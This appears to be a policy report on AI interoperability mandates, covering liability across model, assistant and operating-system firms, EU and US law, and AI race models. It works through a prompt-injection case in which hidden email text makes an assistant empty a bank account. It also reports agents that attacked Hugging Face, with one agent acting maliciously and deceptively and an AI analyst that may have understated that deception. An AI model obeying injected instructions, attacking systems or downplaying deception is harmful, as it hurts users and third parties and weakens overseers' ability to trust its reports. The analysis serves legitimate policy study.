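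METR also found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect this to happen on a much larger scale. They argue that human-level general ability might first appear in a network of narrower agents that pass each task to the agent best at it. In their example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures and a third analyses them. They consider MCP and A2A critical to this scenario because agents need a common way to find and use each other's skills. They worry that the network could grow faster than its safety measures, and that people might not notice when it became dangerous because no single developer would test the whole network.

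Evidence that coordination makes agents more capable is mixed. Anthropic gave 45 Mythos Preview agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266, while agents working separately found 21. But the coordinated agents processed about four times as much text, and about half of the flaws they found were in parts of the software the separate agents had not been told to search. In the parts both groups searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. The agents with a forum built their own tools and specialised, which is some support for the DeepMind scenario.

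Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade in markets cut off from the open internet, where people check the results before they affect real systems. Their proposal conflicts with a mandate that would require every company to accept requests from any agent that follows the protocol. A government could avoid this conflict by applying the mandate only inside such a market, but that would remove much of the convenience that makes agents attractive.

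### Leaving, switching and checking

Connections may also make it easier to respond to a failure. If users can easily move their data and tools to another provider, a company with a poor safety record should lose customers. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) cites research that links lower switching costs to more customers leaving and stronger competition, but notes that other researchers doubt this always holds.

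So far, business customers seem to switch models less than the technology allows. In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, 11% of companies had changed their model supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Those that switched mostly wanted better performance. Safety could matter more to customers after a visible failure, such as a leak of private conversations. It is less likely to affect their choices when the danger is to other people, such as when a developer has weak safeguards against biological weapons.

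Switching during an outage has clearer benefits. OpenAI's services were disrupted for more than ten hours on 10 June 2025, and a business that had already connected a second supplier could have kept working. Switching would also help when a government forces a model's withdrawal, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. MCP makes switching easier because a business can keep the same connections to its calendar or database when it changes models.

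A business that wants a reliable backup for its AI supplier needs to know what the two suppliers have in common. If each is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and their outages are independent, both will be down together for about an hour a year. If half of each supplier's outages come from a service they share, both will be down together for about 44 hours. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. The business should also test the backup beforehand, because a different model may respond differently to the same instructions.

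Easy switching can also help attackers, because they can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe alone. Jones and colleagues showed this in a 2025 paper, which Srinivasan and colleagues cite.

One company's model or staff can also check another's work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes. Each company learned something that its own testing might have missed or treated as normal. The tests used ordinary API access with some safeguards relaxed. A duty to sell access could keep such tests possible if relations between the companies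 worsened, but it would have to cover the relaxed safeguards as well.

The Hugging Face investigation shows why a model from another developer might be useful. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* online pointed out that METR had mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' records, even though that model had taken part in the incident. In one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR did not see the analyst lie and had no specific evidence that it had understated the deception on purpose. Another developer's model might have described the action more plainly, unless the two models tended to make the same errors. But OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read confidential records, and it might reasonably have refused.

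Common interfaces also help outside evaluators, as the two experiments on groups of agents illustrate on a small scale. Paliskara and colleagues used Inspect, free testing software from the UK AI Security Institute, to compare models from three developers. Srinivasan and colleagues used Anthropic's own software for running agents and tested only Claude models, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Those findings would be more useful to regulators if they also covered OpenAI's and Google's models. Requiring developers to support a common testing interface could fix this with little effort, and need not give competitors any access.

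### Would agents connect services anyway?

The comparison between connected and separate systems may soon be outdated. Marro and Torr argue that AI agents will connect digital services whether or not their owners agree. Agents can translate between data formats, so joining two services no longer takes weeks of programming. They can also use websites made for people, so a company that refuses to offer an API may still have agents using its site. On WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, the best score rose from about 9% in March 2023 to 72% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78%.

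If that is right, a government can influence only whether the connections between services are secure or improvised, not whether they exist. Marro and Torr propose a signed document that lists what each agent may do, software that checks every action against it, and a way to stop the agent or undo its actions. They accept that agents bring new security problems, and that a few agent companies could become the new gatekeepers. They were also concerned that MCP and A2A each came from a single company. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, which makes that concern weaker.

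Their claim that interoperability is unavoidable goes too far. Companies can block agents they detect, and they can sue. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon's site. An agent also can't use a website to get something the website doesn't offer, such as a private model's weights or the ability to make a phone respond to a new wake word. The argument is strongest for services that people already use through a screen, and it supports common protocols between agents much more than the other kinds of mandate.

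For those services, the argument is much like the case for open banking over password sharing. An agent that clicks through a shop's website poses the same problem as a company that logs in with a customer's password, because the shop may not know an agent is there, who built it or what the user has allowed it to do. With an interface built for agents, the shop could identify the agent, limit what it may buy and cut it off if it misbehaves. Marro and Torr doubt that regulators will act quickly enough to provide this, and prefer to start with voluntary standards. The growth of MCP and A2A suggests that voluntary standards can spread quickly, but a company that profits from keeping rival agents out has little reason to adopt them.

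## Who answers for harm when several firms' systems are joined?

A shop can use an interface built for agents to identify whose agent placed an order, but not to determine which company should be held responsible if the order causes harm. The agent may combine one firm's model, a second firm's software and a third firm's operating system. Scholars call this the problem of many hands, in which each firm controls part of what happens and none sees all of it.

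The problem of many hands is older than modern AI. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that co-author Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996: many hands, treating software bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and companies owning software while disclaiming liability for it.

In 2023, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued that firms in an AI supply chain, linked by flows of data, produce an outcome together, but that each can see only a short way along the chain, up to its "accountability horizon". An app developer may know which model it rents but not how the model's developer trained it, and that developer may not know what the app does with the model's answers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which draws on their work, notes that researchers have still documented relatively little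 about which organisations depend on which.

A supplier may keep a risk confidential or not know it has created one. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that some risks arise only when several firms' technologies interact, so testing each part alone doesn't reveal them. Interoperability makes such risks more common. The paper would divide responsibility according to what each firm contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

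### An emptied account

People who argue about responsibility often run together three questions: who could have prevented the harm, who can prove what happened, and who pays.

Suppose a user installs firm B's assistant, which runs on firm A's model. Firm C makes the phone's operating system, and the law requires firm C to let rival assistants operate other apps. The user asks the assistant to pay an electricity bill that came by email. The email contains hidden instructions for the model to send the user's savings to a thief. The assistant opens the user's banking app, reads the security code from a text message, enters it and transfers €6,000.

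| Company | What it could have done | What its records might show |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A (model) | Trained the model to resist hidden instructions better | The email's text and the model's response |
| Firm B (assistant) | Asked the user to confirm the payee and amount | The user's request and the steps the assistant took |
| Firm C (operating system) | Stopped assistants from reading security codes | Which assistant pressed which buttons |
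| The bank | Held a large transfer to a new payee | The login and the transfer |

Any of the four could probably have stopped the theft, and each can argue that another should have. The evidence is also split among them. A's records might contain the hidden text, but only C and the bank can show that money moved because of it. A may also have agreed to keep no records of B's traffic.

The user should ask the bank first, since it must normally refund unauthorised payments. The bank might argue that letting an assistant control a banking app was grossly negligent, a question courts have yet to settle. Even if the bank pays, someone has to decide whether A, B or C should reimburse it.

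### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A is the provider of a general-purpose model, so it must document the model for firms that build on it and, if the model is among the most capable, assess and reduce its systemic risks. B is the provider of an AI system. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the upstream firm normally keeps the duties for the model and the downstream firm takes on the duties for the system.

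C is harder to classify under the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that outside companies often make the tools that agents use, and that the Act does not treat these companies as providers of models or systems. In this case, C has duties for its own AI products but few for the interface that B's assistant used.

B could become the provider of the modified model if it changed A's model enough. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines count a change that took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If A used 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, B would have to use more than 10²⁵. If B can't find out or estimate A's figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third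 of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to Freshfields.

The rule of thumb works poorly for safety. Training away a model's refusals takes very little computing power, so B could make A's model much more dangerous without coming near the threshold. A regulator could still find that systemic risk had changed significantly, but B could easily argue that it had not.

The Act has a separate test for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Amendments proposed by the European Commission took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They specify what the original provider must give the new one, including technical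 documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. But the original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so B could avoid the duty by adding one sentence to its terms.

The amendments also make clear that the provider of a high-risk system needs written agreements with the suppliers of its AI model, tools and other components. These agreements must specify the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to use these contracts to set terms for logging, model updates, audits and support after an incident.

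That duty would help in the case of the emptied account, but it probably would not apply, because an assistant that pays household bills is probably not high-risk. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that the Commission would count linked agents as high-risk when their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, and paying an electricity bill does not appear to be one. The high-risk rules also do not start until December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commission was still writing its guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain.

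The amendments also create a many-hands problem among regulators. When one company makes both the model and the assistant, as Google does with Gemini, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises both. When different companies make them, the Commission supervises the model and a national authority normally supervises the assistant. A mandate that led to more assistants built on other firms' models would divide supervision more often. The two authorities would need to share evidence quickly after an incident.

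Regulators can fine a company that breaks the Act, but the Act contains no right to compensation, so the user cannot use it to recover the lost money.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) entitles people to compensation for harm from a defective product even if its manufacturer was not careless. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. An older AI assistant can still be covered if its developer later substantially modifies it through an update.

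Software counts as a product however the customer receives it, so the Directive covers a model behind an API as well as an app on a phone. A, B and C are all manufacturers. The Directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. If a volunteer group had published A's model on those terms and B had built it into a commercial assistant, the user could hold B, but not the group, liable for the model's defects.

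But the Directive probably does not cover the stolen €6,000. It compensates for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people do not use professionally, but not for financial loss without any of these, known as pure economic loss. The user would have to rely on the bank's refund, a contract with B or national negligence law. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made negligence claims easier.

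Suppose the hidden text also made the assistant delete the user's only copies of family photographs. The Directive would cover the cost of recovering them. A court would ask whether the assistant was as safe as the public is entitled to expect, taking into account other products likely to connect to it. If it found the assistant defective, the thief's part in the harm would not reduce B's liability as the manufacturer.

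A's model is a component of B's assistant. If the model was defective and made the assistant defective, the user could claim from both firms. A could avoid liability by proving that the defect came from B's design or instructions, for example because B had told the model to obey any text that looked like a bill. When several firms are liable, the user can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that firm can then seek a share from the others. If recovering the photographs cost €3,000 and B was insolvent, A would have to pay all of it. B's contract with A cannot limit what either owes the user.

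The Directive also makes the case easier to prove. Once the user shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the user need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works. A defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

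These disclosure rules apply only to defendants, and national law governs evidence that others hold. A user who sued only B might struggle to get C's records of which buttons the assistant pressed. Suing all three would be safest, but it is expensive for a loss of this size. Consumer groups can bring some claims together, which may matter more in practice than the rules on proof.

### American law and proposals

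American law is less settled. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the main routes for holding developers liable are product liability and unjust enrichment, which makes a company give up profits it earned unfairly at others' expense. The paper finds no established doctrine for failures of autonomous agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also considers it uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because so many firms share responsibility. American product liability also generally excludes purely financial losses, which would be an obstacle to a claim over the emptied account.

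The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A would probably be the first to face liability, even though B failed to ask for confirmation. A victim would know whom to sue, and a frontier developer can usually pay. A can also fix a weakness for all its customers at once. But B and C would have less reason to be careful unless A could recover money from them. Much would also depend on whether B's own customer counts as a third party.

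The draft would fit badly with a duty to sell model access. A developer that must serve a careless competitor and pay for the harm its model causes in the competitor's systems would in effect be insuring that competitor. The developer would need a right to recover its losses, or to refuse customers who ignore basic precautions.

Other proposals divide liability differently. The AI LEAD Act, a bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, treats an AI system as a product and distinguishes developers from deployers, though one company can be both. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers, according to Stone's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would instead shield frontier developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally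 or recklessly, provided they publish safety protocols and transparency reports.

The closest American counterpart to the EU Directive is a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The *Product liability model bill* (2026) would treat the frontier developer as a manufacturer and allow joint liability along the supply chain. The institute's *Product liability model bill one pager* (2026) adds that each party's share would follow its actual contribution to the harm, and that contracts could not shift the developer's liability onto others. The developer would stop being the manufacturer only if someone altered the model substantially and in a way the developer could not foresee. Developers know that people train refusals out of models, so one that published its weights might find it hard to argue that it could not foresee such a change.

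*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes a scheme more lenient toward developers, in which a company that strips the safeguards from a model it reaches through an API bears more of the liability and the developer less. That seems fair if the developer made the safeguards reasonably hard to remove, but less so if a customer could turn them off with a setting.

### California's suit against OpenAI

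On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta alleges OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and that its safety promises were deceptive. He calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the community. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

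*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI's reply may persuade a judge that the suit is unfair, but it also makes the attack look more foreseeable, because OpenAI can't easily claim to be surprised by a problem it says the whole industry recognises.

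This case is simpler than the emptied account because OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and designed the isolation that failed. It could have prevented most of the harm, and it holds most of the records. The suit could still matter for joined systems because a nuisance claim concerns danger to the public, so California may not need to trace each victim's loss to a particular defect. If the claim succeeds, a state might use the same theory against a company that carelessly connected a dangerous agent to other firms' services. Such a suit would aim to prevent harm but would do little to compensate the people already harmed.

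### Whether compulsion changes fault

Firm C did not choose to let B's assistant operate the bank's app. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company is not liable if it proves that a defect was due to compliance with legal requirements. The defence is narrow, because compliance must be "precisely the reason" for the defect. C could use it if the mandate forbade the safeguard that would have stopped the theft, but not if the mandate allowed C to block assistants from accessing security codes and C never did.

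Under the Android decision, Google can require certification for screen automation, so it would have trouble blaming the law for a poor certification process. It cannot require certification for the live stream from the microphone and screen. If a malicious app abused that stream, Google could argue that the law had prevented it from checking the app, although it would still have to explain why its consent notices failed.

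If the law requires C to offer an interface that any assistant may use, C seems to be liable only for defects in its own software, not for those in B's assistant. Under the Directive, a manufacturer is liable for a connected component if it authorised or consented to the connection, and merely making the connection technically possible does not count as consent.

Certification complicates this, because a court might well find that C authorised the connection by examining and approving the assistant. C would answer that it had to approve any assistant that met the published conditions. No court has ruled on the point. If certification brings liability, an operating system maker will check assistants more thoroughly but will also look for reasons to reject them. If it brings none, the maker can run careless checks at little risk, and harm from rival assistants might even help it sell its own.

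The fairest rule is for a firm to answer for whatever the mandate left it free to decide. C shouldn't be at fault for admitting B if it had no right to refuse, but it should be if it built an interface that exposed security codes unnecessarily, or if it ignored reports of earlier thefts when it could have suspended B. Likewise, a developer ordered to sell model access should answer for selling a badly tested model, because the order didn't require it to do that.

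This rule leaves a gap when the regulator forbade the precaution that would have prevented the harm. The victim could sue the Commission, but EU courts award damages only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law, and a reasonable mistake is unlikely to qualify. The Directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for people who cannot recover damages from anyone, but it does not require them to. A government that orders firms to connect their systems should probably set up such a scheme in advance, at least for harms that its restrictions make harder to prevent.

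### How a mandate might weaken responsibility, or clarify it

When companies connect by choice, the stronger one can set conditions. C might ask B for an indemnity, a promise to cover C's losses if B's assistant causes harm. It might also demand insurance and the right to inspect B's security. A mandate weakens this bargaining power. The Android decision bars Google from attaching commercial conditions to certification, and a rival could argue that an indemnity is one. If that argument succeeded, C would have to admit firms that could not pay for the harm they caused. A mandate would also give firms in the chain a new way to shift blame, since C could blame the law and B could blame C's interface.

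More connections also make harm harder to trace. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes platforms where agents absorb strategies from thousands of others, each of which may have a different developer and user. If one of these agents then causes harm, investigators may be unable to connect it to any single person's decision. A strong duty to accept requests from any agent would create more such cases, adding to the problem that agents in a group tend to leave problems to one another.

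But without a mandate, systems are often connected with no agreement at all, as when an assistant operates a bank's website without the bank's knowledge. A regulator that compels a connection can also require written terms and make them the same for every firm. In *Rules for high risk AI systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr suggests that the AI Office publish voluntary model contract terms for sharing information along the supply chain. For a compulsory interface, such terms could be binding. They might require B to tell C when it replaces the model behind its assistant, and specify which firm compensates the user first while the firms dispute who is liable.

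Logs would provide much of the proof needed. Each task could carry a reference number that every firm records with its part of the work. In the case of the emptied account, investigators could use that number to match the hidden text in A's records to the steps B's assistant took, the buttons pressed on the phone and the bank's transfer. This would show them that the instruction came from the email and that nobody asked the user to confirm it. The Directive would give firms a reason to keep such records, because a court must presume a defect when a product lacks logging that safety law requires. A logging rule in a competition order might not count as safety law, so legislators would have to specify that it does.

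Detailed logs could compromise privacy by revealing what was on the user's screen. Firms could keep most of the record encrypted and open it only after an incident. Logs also show what an agent did more reliably than why it did it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that tracing an outcome to earlier actions is hard even for one agent, and harder for a group. They point to company law as a model, because it can hold a firm liable without anyone having to identify which employee was to blame.

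*How to Count AIs* (2026) develops that idea by proposing "A-corps", legal entities that could each represent any collection of agents. A victim would identify the A-corp they had dealt with and trace it to a responsible human. B might register one A-corp for all the copies of its assistant, so that nobody would have to establish which copy made the transfer. The danger is that B would leave the A-corp with no money to compensate victims. The paper recommends that courts have little patience with such manipulation, but requiring insurance would protect victims sooner.

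Insurance would also protect C and A. Under joint liability, a liable firm that still has money may have to pay the share of those that don't, so a mandate that admits small companies without insurance shifts their risk to large ones. A mandate could let C require the same cover from every assistant developer, and require a regulator to check that the amount is reasonable. Insurers might charge more for an assistant that never asks for confirmation, which would give B a reason to change it.

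*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* points to pooled funds, like the American one for vaccine injuries, as a way to compensate people for harm that nobody can trace. That fund pays about 60% of its awards as settlements, without an official decision on whether a vaccine caused the injury. Firms that use a compulsory interface could pay into a similar fund. If they all paid the same rate, careful firms would subsidize careless ones, so the rate should depend on each firm's record.

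These remedies all assume that a known company is still running the system. They suit an order to open a phone and, almost as well, an order to sell model access. If developers were forced to publish their weights, anyone could run the models without keeping logs, identifying themselves or buying insurance. A victim might be able to find only the original developer, even though it had no choice about publishing and no way to stop the person who caused the harm.

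## Do more competitors mean less safety?

Developers that fear losing to a rival have a reason to hurry, even if liability encourages them to be careful. A mandate could strengthen or weaken that fear by helping new developers enter the market, bringing weaker ones closer to the leader, or making losing less damaging. A simple model of an AI race shows why these changes have different effects on safety.

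### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team that raises its safety by 0.1 needs 0.1 more capability to keep its place. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

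A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins safely, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *d* (they write ∆). If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is therefore worth about *s* − *d* to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its AI would work. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up will accept defeat if

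*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of *s* = min(1, *d*/*e*), where *d* is its lead. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, it chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If *e* were 0.5, it would choose 0.6 with the same lead.

The overall risk is the average of 1 − *s* over all possible leads. With *n* teams, and *m* no larger than *e*, it is 1 − *m*/(*e*(*n* + 1)). If *m* is larger than *e*, some leaders are far enough ahead to choose complete safety, and the risk is that formula plus (*m* − *e*)^(*n*+1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)*m*^*n*).

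### How a mandate could raise or lower the risk

The table uses invented values in this formula to illustrate the mechanism, not to estimate real risk. Armstrong and colleagues did not apply their model to interoperability.

| Assumed effect of the mandate | Teams | *m* | *e* | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Access halves the gaps in capability | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 83% |
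| Access assures the loser of a share | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 23% |
| Access does both | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 42% |
| Access brings in three more teams | 5 | 1 | 1 | 83% |

Halving the gaps raises the risk because the leader has a smaller lead to give up for safety. Going from two teams to five raises it by the same amount, since the average lead falls from a third to a sixth in both cases. Five is a realistic number of teams. In March 2026 a White House official said the United States had "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

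Giving the loser a share of the gains lowers the risk because the runner-up has less reason to gamble. For a given number of teams, the risk depends only on the ratio of the gaps between teams (*m*) to their enmity (*e*), so a mandate that halved both would leave the risk unchanged.

But the loser's share would have to be large. Suppose the teams care only about money and the loser normally gets nothing, so that *e* = 1. To bring *e* down to 0.25, the winner would have to give its rival three dollars for every four it kept, or 43% of the prize. A rival that buys model access at commercial prices keeps only the profit on what it builds, which is probably a much smaller share. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model of the race to study a more direct approach, in which developers promise in advance to share extremely large profits.

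The model therefore gives some reason to worry about a duty to sell access to rival developers. If rivals could distil the leader's AI model, the gaps in capability would shrink, and the business they gained might not reduce enmity enough to offset this. Opening phones to rival assistants is less worrying because it gives rivals customers without giving them the leader's capabilities. It might still increase the number of teams by helping more developers survive.

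### Testing the assumptions

Surprisingly, more information can raise the risk in the model. With two teams, *m* = 2 and *e* = 1, the risk is 42% if everyone knows everyone's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and zero if teams don't know even their own. A team that doesn't know how capable it is has less reason to think that a small cut in safety would decide the race. Model access would let rivals measure the leader's capability more accurately, but developers already publish test results and sell to the public, so a mandate would probably add little to what rivals know.

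Adding teams does not always increase the danger either. When *e* = 0.5, *m* = 5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Two other assumptions matter more for mandates. The first is that the race happens once and has an outright winner, whereas real developers release new models every few months and can recover from a bad year. The second is that every cut in safety adds the same amount of speed. Some safety work, such as long testing before a release, does slow a developer down, but work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it easier to sell.

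The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that the risk falls on the team that ignored safety procedures, which gives a company more reason to be careful. That assumption suits a leak of customer data, which mostly damages the company responsible, but not an engineered pandemic.

A little evidence comes from people playing a simplified AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's previous move. This fits poorly with the model, in which a team that is far behind gains nothing by cutting safety. If real developers behave like these players, access that let a trailing developer keep up safely might prevent some recklessness. The result is only suggestive, because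 players have much less at stake than a company and no safety staff to object.

### Models in which developers choose their pace

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies how fast developers move through a period of rapid AI progress. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time. A catastrophe at any developer ruins them all, but a developer that gets through this period earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

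Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, before a developer will accept it. With *N* competing developers, the reduction has to be at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

per month. Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value, and *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning. With three developers, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 7.5% and *π* = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3%. If one rule set the pace for all three, it would be only 0.25%, because no developer could gain on another and the rule would take account of the whole hazard.

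| Case | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two competing developers | 28 months | 53% |
| Three competing developers | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five competing developers | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, with a head start half as decisive | 29 months | 49% |
| Three, under one rule for all | 69 months | 6% |

Gan takes the 75% figure from a published scenario rather than estimating it. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%. If the starting figure is below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes developers race as fast as Gan assumes. The direction of the results is therefore more useful than their size. Gan also reports a version in which each added developer brings its own fixed hazard. Developers may then slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases tested.

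The result for a less decisive head start is the best theoretical support for some mandates. Gan suggests that arriving first might matter less if customers can switch to a later model, which portability and common protocols make easier. These measures might also attract another developer. But if *κ* were halved and a fourth developer joined, the threshold under Gan's other assumptions would be about 5.8%, still well below 8.3%.

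Gan also finds that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if each immediately published all its capability findings, since nobody could get ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, equally capable teams take the greatest risks, because each can still win by cutting safety. An order to publish weights seems closer to this second case, because it would reveal finished models but not the research behind the next ones, so a developer could still build a private lead. Gan accepts that delays and private research would bring back part of the race. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals and misuse by people who download the weights.

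Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the firms share a risk of disaster whenever the more capable one gets ahead of that research. The firms race if the risk is low, and may either race or hold back if it is intermediate. If it is high, restraint is the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies. So competitors can restrain themselves without a law, but only if they believe the danger to themselves is serious.

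They also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide their internal capabilities, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but the teams in their model choose once and can't react to each other. Real developers can react, so openness about internal models probably encourages restraint. A duty to sell access would reveal only models already on sale, so a duty to report internal test results to a regulator would help more.

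### The dispute over bank competition

Economists have debated for decades whether competition makes banks safer, and they have far more data on banks than anyone has on AI. Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) made the classic case that it does not. Limits on competition had made American bank licences valuable, and a bank that failed lost its licence. As those limits weakened, banks had less to lose by failing. Deposit insurance made this worse, because insured customers had little reason to leave a risky bank.

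Keeley compared large American bank holding companies in the 1970s and 1980s, using the market value of a bank's assets relative to their book value as a sign of market power. Banks with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests depositors with money at risk considered them safer. This finding is a correlation, and good management might explain both the high values and the lower risk.

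John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló reached the opposite conclusion in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005). They pointed out that a bank with few rivals charges more for loans, and borrowers who owe more interest may take bigger risks to repay it. In a 2006 paper with Abu Al Jalal, they tested this on about 2,500 small American banks and on a separate sample from 134 countries, and found that banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail.

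David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo combined the two effects in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010). Competition lowers interest rates, so fewer borrowers default, but the bank also earns less interest to cover its losses on those who do. For example, suppose a bank lends $100 at 10% and loses 6% of its loans. It earns $9.40 in interest on the rest, more than enough to cover the $6 loss. If competition cuts the rate to 5% and losses to 5%, the bank earns only $4.75 and loses $5. In their model, new competitors tend to make banks safer when the market has few banks and riskier when it already has many.

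Frontier developers have a cushion similar to the bank's, since profits fund safety staff and make it easier to delay a release. A valuable company also has more to lose from a scandal, though this is a weak restraint on catastrophic risk because the public would lose far more than the shareholders. If competition makes monitored models cheaper, fewer customers may turn to open-weight models that nobody monitors, which loosely parallels the effect on borrowers.

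The banking research gives good reason to doubt that competition always helps or always harms safety, but it can't show how many AI developers would be too many. Banks also operate under capital requirements, which limit how much risk they can take regardless of how many rivals they have. An interoperability mandate for frontier AI would be safer if every developer, whether it sells access or buys it, had to meet a comparable minimum standard.

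### Emissions testers that compete for customers

Vehicle testing provides more direct evidence of competition weakening a safeguard. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Price limits kept the garages from competing freely by charging less. Garages with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

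The study was observational, so garages in crowded areas may have differed in other ways. But the loss of customers fits the explanation that garages were lenient to keep business. Drivers want their cars to pass, and other people breathe most of the pollution.

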